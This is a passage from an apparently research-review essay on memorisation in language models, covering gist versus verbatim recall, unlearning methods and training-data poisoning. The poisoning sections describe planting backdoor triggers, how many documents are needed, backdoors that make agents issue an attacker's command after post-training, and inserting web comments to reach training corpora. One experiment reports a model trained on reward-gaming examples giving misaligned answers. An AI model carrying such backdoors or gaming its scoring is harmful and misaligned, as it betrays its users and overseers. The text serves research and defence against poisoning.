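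Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning, also reproduced some of its training questions word for word. The probability of some questions rose from about 10⁻¹¹ before this training to 10⁻⁵ after it, so encoding them with the model takes about 20 fewer bits. Tan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning stored none of the secrets they planted, but those secrets were in the answers, which the model had to discover.

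### Plots, characters and style

In fiction, the equivalent of semantic extraction is non-literal copying, which *Anchored Decoding* (2026) defines as reusing a work's characters, events or plot elements in different words. For example, when Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, the model produced no near-verbatim passage long enough to count, but it wrote its own version of the opening scene, in which pale figures come out of the trees and Ser Waymar fights them while Will looks on. Ahmed and colleagues did not measure how often the models retold a book this way.

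It is hard to tell whether such a scene comes from the novel, because reviews, summaries and fan sites describe the same events. *Anchored Decoding* uses a benchmark with the same problem. The benchmark prompts a model with a sentence from a plot summary and checks whether the resulting story reuses the novel's characters and events. The list of characters comes from CliffsNotes study guides, so a model could have learned the names without being trained on the novel.

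*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) shows that meaning can survive when a model's recall of exact wording is disrupted. The researchers tried to suppress memorised passages by altering the activations of Pythia 2.8B as it generated text. Without suppression, 53.5% of outputs were exact reproductions, and another 30.7% were similar in meaning to the original but not exact. Weak suppression reduced the exact share and raised the inexact but similar share to 35.6%. Some of this similarity may not come from memorisation, since two continuations of the same prompt often have the same subject.

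Knowing what a text means may not help a model recall its wording. In *GhazalBench* (2026), Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh tested models on couplets by Hafez and Saadi, classical poets whom Iranians often quote from memory. Given the poet's name and the first verse of a couplet, GPT-5.2 supplied the second verse for 44.5% of the Hafez couplets and 2.6% of the Saadi ones. Adding a prose explanation of the couplet raised the Hafez figure to 51.6%, but the figure was 44.5% again when the explanation was reworded. The original explanation therefore probably helped because it shared words with the verse.

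Most models did much better when they could choose the verse from three options. The Hubble models showed the same pattern, which partial storage would produce.

Style recurs across an author's whole work, so prediction 5 implies that it should last longest, but there is little direct evidence. Llama 3.1 70B imitated the style of *Sandman Slim* without reciting it, but the prompt contained a sample of that style. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 models fine-tuned on English and Dutch texts reproduced nearly all the tested passages exactly or almost exactly, up from almost none before fine-tuning. This is consistent with the compression view, which predicts that a model loses wording only when it lacks room for it.

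### Rare facts and model size

If repetition across many texts is what preserves facts, rarer facts should require larger models, as Pan and colleagues found with fictional people. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tests this in released models with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, such as when a museum was founded or what a little-cited computer scientist works on. A model cannot work out the answers by reasoning. If a founding year could be any of 500, storing it takes about 9 bits, however capable the model.

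Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy on factual recall rose by about 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy. Among models of the same size, accuracy rose by 0.13 points for each month later a model was released, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If factual recall had improved as quickly as efficiency on reasoning benchmarks, the gain would have been 1.29 points per month.

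The study also covers mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The total number of weights accounted for 67% of the variation in these models' accuracy, compared with 41% for the number used per token. This would be expected if storage were the limit, because a fact takes up space even when the model is not using it.

At 9 bits each, all 1,400 tested answers would fit into only about 1.6 kilobytes. A small model misses the obscure facts because so many others are equally rare that it cannot hold them all.

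The fit between score and model size is partly due to how Bojie Li, the study's author, selected the questions. Li sorted them by which of six increasingly capable models could answer them, then dropped the roughly 15% that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong. This favours questions whose difficulty tracks model size. Estimates of a model's size from its score are also rough, with a 90% range of about a factor of three in either direction.

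A wrong answer or a refusal does not prove that a fact is missing from the weights. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 73.5%. Li attributes such declines mainly to more frequent refusals. Reasoning before answering raised scores by an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models, and by 17.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### One text or many

The evidence suggests that most of what large models know about famous books and people is gist learned from regularities across many texts, whether or not the models ever stored any of those texts in detail. Gist could also be a degraded copy of one text, left over after the exact wording is lost. But paraphrases improve recall far more than a degraded copy would predict, and the plots that models can retell are mostly ones that many other writers have described.

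A model can still learn some of a text's content from that text alone. In the OLMo 7B experiment, training on one passage improved the model's predictions for reworded versions of the passage's facts. But it improved predictions for the original wording more, so there is no sign that models retain meaning better than wording when a text is the only source. Prediction 5 therefore seems right about content that recurs in many forms, but unsupported about how a model forgets an individual document.

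A direct test would be to train two models on an unpublished novel, one without any reviews or summaries of it and the other with summaries. Questions about plot and wording should require the same number of bits to answer, because otherwise plot would seem to last longer just because it was easier to test. For example, the model could choose between two endings and between two phrasings of the same sentence. Wei and colleagues have already used the second kind of question. If gist comes from many texts, knowledge of the plot should outlast the wording only in the model that also trained on the summaries.

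## Unlearning: whether memorised text can be removed

A developer may need to remove a text that a model has already trained on because the text is private, copyrighted or wrong. Unlearning means changing the trained model so that it behaves as if the text had never been in its training set. The surest method is to delete the text from the corpus and train again from scratch, but that takes as much compute as the original run. Researchers therefore look for changes to the existing weights that give nearly the same result with less compute.

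The following predictions about unlearning are inferred from the value-per-bit formula, not proven. Bits that hold one passage help to predict only that passage, so removing them should do little harm to the model's predictions of other text. Content that a model infers from many texts should be much harder to remove, because the same bits help to predict all of those texts. Suppressing a passage's wording should leave whatever gist the model learned from other texts.

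Code length also gives unlearning a target. Suppose a passage takes 150 bits to encode under a model that never saw it and 5 bits under the trained model. Unlearning should raise the code length to 150 bits and no further. At 30 bits, the model would produce the passage about once in a billion attempts, but the weights would still hold 120 bits about it. At 400 bits, the model would give the passage far too low a probability for ordinary English, which is a sign that someone tampered with the model. Gradient ascent, a common unlearning method that runs training in reverse to raise the loss on chosen text, has no built-in rule for stopping at the right code length.

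### Unlearning as a rate-distortion problem

Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, treat forgetting and usefulness as a trade-off, much like rate and distortion. Suppose an auditor flips a fair coin to choose where the model's input comes from. On heads, it comes from the data the model may keep. On tails, it comes from a mixture of that data and the data to be forgotten. If Z is the result of the coin toss and S is the model's output, the mutual information I(S; Z) is the number of bits the output reveals about the toss. If it is zero, nobody can tell from the output whether the input came from the source that included the data to be forgotten.

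The objective is to minimise

(1 − λ) C + λ I(S; Z),

where C is the loss of usefulness, such as prediction error on the retained data, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much forgetting matters. Another version caps both quantities, so that I(S; Z) must stay below one limit and the added error on retained data below another.

Ordinary lossy compression is a special case of this unlearning problem. If the thing to be forgotten is the source X itself, the output is a reconstruction X̂, and C is the average distortion, the problem is to minimise the distortion plus λ I(X; X̂). Varying λ then traces out the rate-distortion function. Unlearning in general penalises only the information that the output carries about what should be forgotten, rather than all its information about the source.

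Xu and Strohmer tested the objective on a classifier of handwritten digits. They trained it on all ten digits, then tried to make it unlearn 99.5% of the images of the digit 3. For comparison, they trained another classifier without those images. Their method moved accuracy on the forgotten 3s steadily towards that of the retrained classifier and kept accuracy high on the retained images. Depending on the setting, two methods based on gradient ascent either barely changed the classifier or pushed its accuracy on 3s towards chance.

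A simpler experiment suggests why. The retained data were numbers spread evenly between −3 and 3, and the forgotten data were bunched around zero. The new objective smoothed out the bunching in the model's outputs. The rival objectives pushed the bunch out towards the edges, because they rewarded any output that looked unlike the forgotten data. Training a model to raise a passage's code to 400 bits is a mistake for the same reason.

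The weakness of the approach is that I(S; Z) describes the model's outputs, not its weights. In the digit experiment, Xu and Strohmer also estimated it from average class probabilities, and an average can look right even when the output for one item still reveals that item.

*Forgetting-MarI* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) applies the objective to language models. Its example is a model trained on two newspaper reports of the same event, one from *The Washington Post*, which the developer may use, and one from *The New York Times*, which it may not. Unlearning should remove the phrasing and content that only the *Times* article supplied, but keep the facts that the *Post* also reported, because a model retrained without the *Times* article would still learn them.

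Other methods try to erase everything in the unwanted text. In examples from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, full erasure left the model with difficulty finishing sentences, whereas the more selective method produced new but coherent completions. We would expect this if removing shared content damages the model, but a few sample completions are weak evidence.

The group also proves that a low value of the information term limits how much better the model predicts the forgotten text from its own preceding words than from those of a retained text. The limit is loose for real prose. Suppose the forgotten text makes up a tenth of the combined data and the model gives each token of that text a probability of at least 1% with either set of preceding words. The information term would have to be less than a ten-millionth of a bit to guarantee a difference below one bit per token. Less probable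 tokens weaken the guarantee further.

### When only the model and the request are available

Both of these methods compare the model's behaviour on forgotten and retained data, but someone who has downloaded an open model may have only the weights and the text to be removed. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) show that these are often not enough to match retraining without that text, because training can discard information that a later deletion would need.

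One of their examples is a learner that keeps only the smallest number with a positive label. If one data set contains the positive numbers 3, 5 and 9, and another contains 3, 8 and 9, training on either gives the same model, "3". After a request to delete the 3, retraining would give 5 on the first data set and 8 on the second. An unlearning algorithm that sees only the model and the request receives the same inputs in both cases, so it must respond in the same way. If it answers 5, it is wrong about the second data set. If it picks 5 or 8 at random, it is right half the time.

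To succeed every time, the model must carry enough extra information to distinguish the possible results of retraining. Let S be the training data, M the trained model, U₁, U₂ and so on a list of possible deletion requests, and W₁, W₂ and so on the models that retraining would produce after each one. Radić and colleagues prove that

I(M; S) ≥ H(W₁ | U₁) + H(W₂ | W₁, U₁, U₂) + … − an allowance for inexact unlearning.

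Each term counts only the information a retrained model adds beyond the earlier ones, so requests that lead to the same answer do not count twice.

Exact unlearning can require much more information about the training data than the model contains. With 1,000 training examples spread over 1,024,000 possible positions, the smallest positive number in the case that Radić and colleagues analyse carries 10 bits of information about the data. Exact unlearning of any 100 examples requires at least 1,000 bits. In another case, based on ridge regression, the fitted model is the same for every data set they consider, so it contains no information about which one was used. Exact deletion of single examples would still require about 0.2 bits for every example in the training set.

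The value-per-bit formula implies a similar problem for language models. Deleting a stored passage frees its bits, and an ideal model retrained without the passage would use them to store the text that had just missed the cutoff. The old weights do not hold that text, so an edit based on them alone cannot add it. For a single novel, the edited and retrained models would differ very little, because a novel takes up so little of a large model's capacity.

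The theorem also sets a demanding standard, because the guarantee must hold for every possible data set and request. It does not apply to a developer who still has the corpus, and it does not rule out the more modest goal of stopping a model from reciting a passage. Radić and colleagues have not calculated the bound for modern language models.

### Suppressing the wording

Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Obliviate*, pursue that goal with a method related to Goldfish loss, which hides some tokens during training. Obliviate works on models that have already finished training:

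1. Go through the memorised text and mark a token after every five.
2. At each marked position, take the model's ten most likely tokens, remove the memorised one and rescale the probabilities of the others.
3. Train the model to match these new probabilities at the marked positions and its original probabilities everywhere else.

The researchers first trained four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters to reproduce ten artificial articles of about 380 words each. Before Obliviate was applied, the longest match between a model's output and an article averaged more than 360 words. Afterwards it was four or five words, even though the researchers tried many different prompts and kept the longest match. For excerpts from ten famous books in the models' ordinary training data, Obliviate cut the longest match to between two and five words.

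Scores on most tests of general ability hardly changed. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, before treatment for the famous books and 63.5% after. Russinovich and Salem's results include some losses above 1%, although they report that all losses stayed below that level. On Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 70.6% to 68.5% after treatment for the artificial articles and from 73.4% to 71.6% after treatment for the books.

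Obliviate leaves most of the bits for a passage in place, so its small side effects don't show that those bits are easy to remove. Suppose a model gives every token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, and treatment lowers eight of them to one in a thousand. The code for the passage grows from 0.7 bits to about 80, so the model almost certainly won't recite it. But the model still predicts each of the other 42 tokens with near certainty when given the correct preceding text. Modifying fewer tokens worked less well, though marking only about 2% of them still cut the longest match from more than 380 to 68. Modifying every token made the model start repeating words and lowered its score on one benchmark by 7%.

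Chen and colleagues' method, ParaPO, targets recitation in general rather than particular texts. They collected 16,000 web passages that a model could largely reproduce, had a larger model paraphrase each one, and trained the first model to prefer the paraphrase to the original. They compared this with gradient ascent on a set of book excerpts. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B, all in percent.

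| | Original model | Gradient ascent on books | ParaPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book snippets largely reproduced | 15.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Web snippets largely reproduced | 33.4 | 28.2 | 21.6 |
| 11-word overlaps in creative writing | 17.3 | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 64.0 | 63.9 | 61.2 |
| School mathematics | 58.0 | 61.0 | 53.5 |
| Famous texts quoted on request | 26.5 | 17.0 | 1.5 |

Gradient ascent did best on the books, almost eliminating reproduction of the excerpts, but it had trained on those same excerpts. It did not measurably lower knowledge or mathematics scores, which fits the idea that removing one passage should do little harm elsewhere. However, it weakened the model's recall of famous quotations, which were not a target of the unlearning. ParaPO reduced copying from sources it had not trained on, but it nearly eliminated recall of quotations and lowered the other scores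 by several points. On Qwen 2.5 7B, ParaPO lowered the MMLU score by only about one point, and the mathematics score rose.

Chen and colleagues also ran the clearest test of whether the wording was still in the weights. They trained a version of Tülu 3 8B, a chat model based on Llama 3.1 8B, with instructions that either allowed or discouraged copying. When the instructions discouraged it, the model largely reproduced 7.6% of web snippets and 10.5% of famous texts. When they allowed it, the same model largely reproduced 16.1% and 27.5%, close to the original model's 19.9% and 28.0%. Most of the wording had therefore survived, and the training had mainly taught the model when to reproduce it.

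Neither study directly tested whether the models retained the meaning of the suppressed texts; their benchmarks measure general ability, not knowledge of those texts. Russinovich and Salem concede that a determined user could still get information about the content from a treated model, and Chen and colleagues concede that ParaPO does not target plots, characters or style. The earlier experiment on suppressing exact recall in Pythia 2.8B provides better evidence that a model can retain the gist of a text after it stops reproducing the wording.

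### Where memorised text sits in the weights

More thorough removal would mean finding the weights that store memorised text and deleting it from them. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for such weights by measuring how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. If only one passage depends on a direction, moving along it greatly raises the loss on that passage but barely changes the loss on other text, so the average loss over a large sample looks flat in that direction. The average loss still curves steeply in directions that many texts share.

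The researchers measured this curvature over about 20 million tokens and removed the flattest directions from three layers of OLMo 2 7B. The edit reduced the share of a set of memorised training passages that the model could reproduce from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a separate set of historical quotations, the rate fell to 16.1%. After a rival method, which learns from a list of passages to forget, the model could still reproduce 60.0% of those quotations. The curvature method needed examples of memorised text only to choose which layers to edit.

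The damage to other abilities was uneven, as this table shows.

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recitation of memorised text | 3–16% |

The compression view predicts much of this order, because the order follows how widely each kind of content recurs. Among facts, accuracy on common ones, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, while accuracy on the rarest kind, such as the head of a company, fell by 78%. However, Merullo and colleagues ranked the facts by results from an earlier model, so the ordering by frequency is only approximate.

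Arithmetic is harder to explain this way, because it is a general skill that recurs throughout a corpus. In one word problem, the edited model followed the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model either memorises arithmetic problems or relies on narrow, specialised directions to calculate precisely.

The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity on a sample of the Pile rose from 19.04 to 22.84, which adds an average of about 0.26 bits per token to the code. This suggests that the removed directions held more than memorised passages. The curvature measurement may also matter less than it seems. A cruder edit, which used no text and dropped the smallest components of some weight matrices, gave similar results on the 7-billion-parameter model, though it did clearly worse on the quotations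 in a smaller model.

### Natural text is harder to isolate than noise

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) compared removing natural text with removing random strings. They trained small models on 20,000 short children's stories. In one version, the training data also included 100 ordinary stories repeated 128 times. In the other, the repeated stories had random tokens attached. They then used two standard methods to find and switch off the neurons responsible for the repeated text. Removing the ordinary stories damaged the model's general predictions more than removing the random strings did. One method worked very well on the random strings but poorly on the ordinary stories.

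They also prove, for a simplified network, that gradient descent stores a natural sequence by reusing features that serve general prediction, even when separate features are available. This challenges the idea that the bits about one passage should be removable with little damage to other predictions. A model retrained without the passage can still predict everything else well, so the information is separable in principle. But the number of bits does not determine where training stores them. If training spreads them over weights also used for other predictions, editing the existing model can make those predictions worse.

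Ghosal and colleagues therefore changed the training instead. In their method, 70% of the neurons in each feed-forward layer are active for all text. The rest form a pool, and each document always activates the same small subset of it. Other documents rarely overwrite what those neurons store, so the details of a repeated document build up there, while the shared neurons learn what documents have in common. After training, the developer switches off the whole pool.

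In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, this closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated stories and unseen ones. The models predicted new stories about as well as models trained in the ordinary way on the same repeated data. A stricter design, in which repeated text could update only the neurons reserved for it, failed. It learned more slowly, and switching off the reserved neurons still hurt performance because the rest of the network had come to depend on them.

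The method activates the same neurons each time a document appears, so every copy must be identified. It still worked when up to 10% of the repeats had wrong labels, but much less well at 50%. Near-duplicates in web corpora would make the labelling difficult. Even under good conditions, part of the memorised text stayed in the shared neurons.

### Entanglement and reappearance

The Stanford AI Lab researchers argue that verbatim recall is closely tied to a model's general ability to predict language, so no edit can cleanly remove one without the other. They traced how models complete the opening sentence of the first *Harry Potter* book, which ends with "thank you very much". Predicting "thank" depended on an internal feature associated with the book's characters. Predicting "much" depended only on the preceding "thank" and "very", as it would in any English sentence.

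This is partly how an efficient compressor should work, since a model that already predicts "much" after "thank you very" does not need to store the word again. So recitation always draws on general ability. The stored parts might still be removable, but the experiments on children's stories suggest that ordinary training mixes them with everything else.

Text that seems to have been removed can also come back. The Stanford researchers applied three common unlearning methods to 90 memorised passages and found that different test conditions could bring the text back, with matches 10 to 15 tokens longer than the standard test had found. They conclude that the methods had hidden the text without removing it. Merullo and colleagues ran similar checks on their own edit and on the rival method, and both held up much better than the older techniques.

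A stronger test compares the treated model with one trained without the text. Wei and colleagues made this possible by training matching versions of their Hubble models with and without planted passages. They applied three unlearning methods to the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, then measured its loss on passages from little-read books and its accuracy on planted biographical facts. No method brought performance on the targeted material to the level of the model trained without it while keeping the original performance on everything else.

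## Data poisoning: whether a few documents are enough

In data poisoning, someone other than the developer places documents in the training data to give the model a behaviour the developer does not want. Often the behaviour is a backdoor, which appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Much training text comes from web pages that strangers can change, so the danger depends on how many poisoned documents an attack needs.

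In the compression view, a backdoor is a short rule that links a rare trigger to one response. Every poisoned document repeats the rule, even if the documents have nothing else in common, so by the reasoning of prediction 5 a model should keep the rule and lose the wording around it. The rule should also take up little space. Suppose it needs 50 bits, including its address, and storing it saves 40 bits on each poisoned document. With 250 documents, each stored bit saves 200 bits. If the cutoff for storage in the weights is 6 bits saved per stored bit, as in the earlier example, eight documents are enough. The 50 and the 40 are guesses, but at 250 documents they would have to overstate the saving per stored bit by a factor of more than 30 for a lack of space to keep the rule out.

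### The same number at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and trained three models for each setting. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They measured its effect by comparing the perplexity of a model's output with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down.

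The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor also emerged at a similar stage of each run, when the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text.

The gibberish differed from document to document, so the models must have produced this result by learning what the documents had in common, not by memorising a passage.

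Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers took part in the study, limits the result to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour would take more documents.

A threshold between 100 and 250 documents is far above the eight in the example. Limited capacity is unlikely to explain the difference, because even the smallest model can hold about 2 billion bits at 3.6 bits per parameter. The number of training updates may matter more. In tests on Pythia 6.9B, with a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German, the model needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained many of them. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour, though they did not test this directly.

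### Count, share and capacity

A bit budget predicts that roughly the same number of poisoned documents should be enough for every model in the main poisoning runs, because training data and capacity both grew in proportion to the number of parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, each model had about 0.18 bits of capacity for each token it read. The largest model had about 22 times as much text as the smallest, and 22 times as much capacity. A fixed count therefore need not conflict with prediction 3, that dilution weakens retention, or with the Hubble models, which memorised planted passages less well when the same copies sat in a larger corpus.

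The theory of Gu and colleagues even implies that the number of documents needed falls slightly as models grow. In their experiments, the lowest frequency at which a model could learn a fact was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. If the corpus grows in proportion to the model, the number of occurrences needed is inversely proportional to size raised to the power 0.152, so it falls by a little over a third between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Tests at 100, 250 and 500 documents are too coarse to detect a change that small.

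Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of data at a fixed model size, which separates the two explanations. They trained the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and on double the usual amount of text. Over this fourfold range, 250 documents always worked and 100 never did. If the required number grew in proportion to the corpus, a threshold above 100 in the smallest corpus would mean one above 400 in the largest, and 250 documents would have failed there. The share of poisoned text therefore cannot determine success. Dilution could still have a weaker effect, since the threshold could have risen by a factor of up to 2.5 without showing up in these tests.

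The researchers also took versions of Pythia 6.9B saved about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and near the end, then trained each on poisoned batches at the same learning rate. All three learned the backdoor after about four batches, although the last had already been trained on four times as much clean text as the first.

In fine-tuning, the backdoor made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. The researchers fitted a formula to these results, which implies that the hundredfold increase raises the number of poisoned examples required by only three or four. They caution that other formulas could fit the same data.

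Two things could explain why dilution would weaken a planted passage but not a backdoor. The backdoor's rule may be worth so much per bit that it stays above the cutoff even when the cutoff rises fourfold, while a passage with 16 copies may be close enough to the cutoff for the same rise to put it below. Interference could also play a part. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it gives the model almost no evidence against the rule, whereas the words of an ordinary passage often appear in clean text with other continuations.

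When Souly and colleagues continued training poisoned Pythia models on only clean text, the German backdoor slowly weakened, much as the Hubble models forgot passages they saw early in training. Much longer training runs might therefore require more poisoned documents, because more clean text would separate them and the model could forget each one before the next.

### Damage to ordinary predictions

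Poisoned documents can also make a model worse at predicting clean text, and this damage depends on their share of the training data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, study how loss on clean text rises with the poisoned fraction ε, but do not study backdoors. In their training runs, the relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law, Cεᵃ, with a non-integer exponent a.

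That is surprising, because a simple argument gives an exponent of 2. If everything varies smoothly, a little poison shifts the weights by an amount proportional to ε. The clean model is at the minimum of its loss, where the slope is zero, so this shift raises the loss only in proportion to ε². Halder and colleagues prove that smooth problems of this kind allow only whole-number exponents, so any other exponent requires a break in the smoothness.

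Their solvable model gets that feature from rare, extreme examples. A learner estimates P quantities from D examples, each of which carries information about just one quantity. The strength of a clean example's signal, U, has a heavy tail:

P(U > t) = t^(−q).

A smaller q means that more of the useful signal comes from a few extreme examples. The learner clips every example at a level τ. Raising τ preserves more of the rare clean signal but also gives each poisoned example more influence, so the best τ depends on ε.

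The outcome depends on how much data there is for each quantity:

- **Data in proportion to parameters.** If P/D stays fixed, each quantity has only a handful of clean examples. A poisoned example that lands on one of them has little to outweigh it and causes a squared error of about τ². This happens to a fraction of the quantities proportional to ε, so the total damage behaves like τ^(−q) + ετ². At the best τ, it grows as ε^(q/(q+2)).
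- **Ample data.** If D is much larger than P, every quantity has many clean and many poisoned examples. The poison's pull on each is only about ετ, and the damage behaves like the square of τ^(−(q−1)) + ετ. At the best τ, it grows as ε^(2−2/q).

For q = 2, the exponents are 1/2 and 1. Cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth therefore cuts the damage to a tenth in the first case and to a hundredth in the second. Simulations matched both exponents, and the fitted exponent moved from one to the other as P/D changed. For q below about 1.24, the damage instead falls faster in the first case.

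A rare trigger resembles the first case, because there are few or no clean examples to outweigh the poisoned ones. This is only an analogy, since the theory concerns average damage. Halder and colleagues need further assumptions to apply the theory to language models, including that training time acts like the clipping level. They also warn that the exponent they derive for language models may not hold when the poisoned share is very small, as it would be with 250 documents in 260 billion tokens.

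### Clean data that strengthens the poison

If a model has a fixed bit budget, adding clean data should weaken a backdoor or leave it unchanged. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in fine-tuning where adding clean data strengthened the backdoor.

Fine-tuning on a model's output can pass on the model's habits even when the output has nothing to do with them, an effect known as subliminal learning. In the main experiment, a copy of Qwen3-8B instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, but the prompts for them all included the same user name. A second copy of Qwen3-8B trained on these 5,000 lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, it answered in German 72.0% of the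 time if the question included the name, and never if it did not. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps as the combined set had no effect.

Adding clean examples also strengthened the poison's effect without subliminal learning. In a second experiment, the poison was 600 training examples that answered a request for a bird species with an obsolete name. Trained on these alone, Qwen3-8B answered general questions like someone from the 19th century 8.1% of the time when the trigger was present. Adding 20,000 clean examples that used current names for the same kind of request raised the rate to 71.9%. A third experiment used examples of a model gaming the way its work was scored, together with a system prompt that asked for such gaming. Trained on those alone, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the same prompt.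 When four fifths of the training set consisted of normal answers under a normal prompt, the rate was 15.7%.

Clarke and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of telling two possible causes apart. In the poisoned lists, the trigger and the task of continuing a number sequence always occur together, so either could be responsible for the trait. The task takes up most of the prompt, and attributing the trait to it requires a smaller change to the model. Ordinary questions do not involve number sequences, so the trait does not appear when the model answers them. Clean lists show the same task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the only explanation.

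Their simple regression model expresses this as

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + m·n_c)),

where L is the fraction of the trait that appears when an ordinary question contains the trigger, and n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The similarity of the clean task to the poisoned one, m, runs from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean data. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples, it is 76%.

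A shortage of space cannot explain any of this, because adding data never creates more room. Code length can still help explain which rule a model learns. If every training example has the trait, a rule that always applies is shorter than one that depends on a trigger, and it fits just as well. Clean examples make the general rule fit worse, so it becomes worth storing the bits that specify the trigger. But this argument does not predict how strongly a trait learned from lists of numbers carries over to conversation.

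The rate of German answers fell to zero when general instructions replaced all the clean number lists. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, while 500 produced German in 18.0% of answers by the end of training. Too much clean data also weakened the trait. With 500 poisoned lists, the rate of German answers in two runs peaked at 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but at only 0% and 2% with 200,000, because most batches then contained no poisoned lists. Clarke and colleagues tested models of 4 and 8 billion parameters and did not test pre-training.

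### What survives post-training

A backdoor from pre-training matters to users only if it survives the later training that turns a model into a product. Souly and colleagues found that the German backdoor in their poisoned Pythia model almost disappeared after they trained the model to answer German questions in English. But that training directly corrected the unwanted behaviour, and a developer could do the same only after guessing what the behaviour was.

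Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more harmful behaviour survives post-training that does not target it. They trained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then post-trained the models on clean data to act as agents that issue computer commands, using fine-tuning on examples, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the agents issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts, for two types of trigger, averaged over three runs.

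| Parameters | First trigger type | Second trigger type |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In a single attempt, the largest model's rates were 50.9% and 1.8%. Without a trigger, the finished agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. For the first trigger type, the largest model's rate was 92.0% after the first stage of post-training, and the last two stages changed it little.

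All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the larger ones had more capacity per token. Prediction 1 implies higher rates in larger models, although larger models also learn more from each exposure.

The claim that 250 documents are enough did not hold in this study. Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents with both trigger types at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and with the first type at 4 billion, and the finished agents never issued the command. The 0.1% in the main experiment corresponds to roughly 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many. With 2,500 documents and the second trigger type, one 4-billion-parameter model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, but a similar run with 50,000 documents reached 0.8%.

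These runs are too noisy to show whether count or share matters for this behaviour. One 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents, reached 20.8% with the second trigger type. None of the three models of the same size that trained on about ten times as many reached that level.

### From web pages to training data

Poisoned documents also have to reach the corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, 2026) estimated how often comments that outsiders post on web pages would end up in training data. They analysed about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and simulated adding comments offline. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for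 format, language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimate that an inserted comment would reach the training data on 0.13% of all pages.

The share is small, but it is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, the open corpus whose filters the researchers used. It is an upper estimate of exposure, not a measure of poison already present, and some sites may block automated comments in ways that are not visible in a saved page. Other developers' filters could give a different figure. At this rate, an attacker would have to target about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus.

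In the same study, Graf and colleagues found weaker persistence than Hu and colleagues did. They poisoned models with claims that favoured one company over a rival. When the poison made up 0.1% of tokens, a 1.3-billion-parameter model became 19.0 percentage points more likely to prefer the favoured company, but instruction tuning reduced that increase to 2.6 points. Larger models lost more of the effect than smaller ones, the reverse of the trend in the agents. Ordinary tuning may have weakened this poison because it had no trigger, but no experiment has compared poison with and without a trigger under the same post-training.

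### Deduplication and filtering

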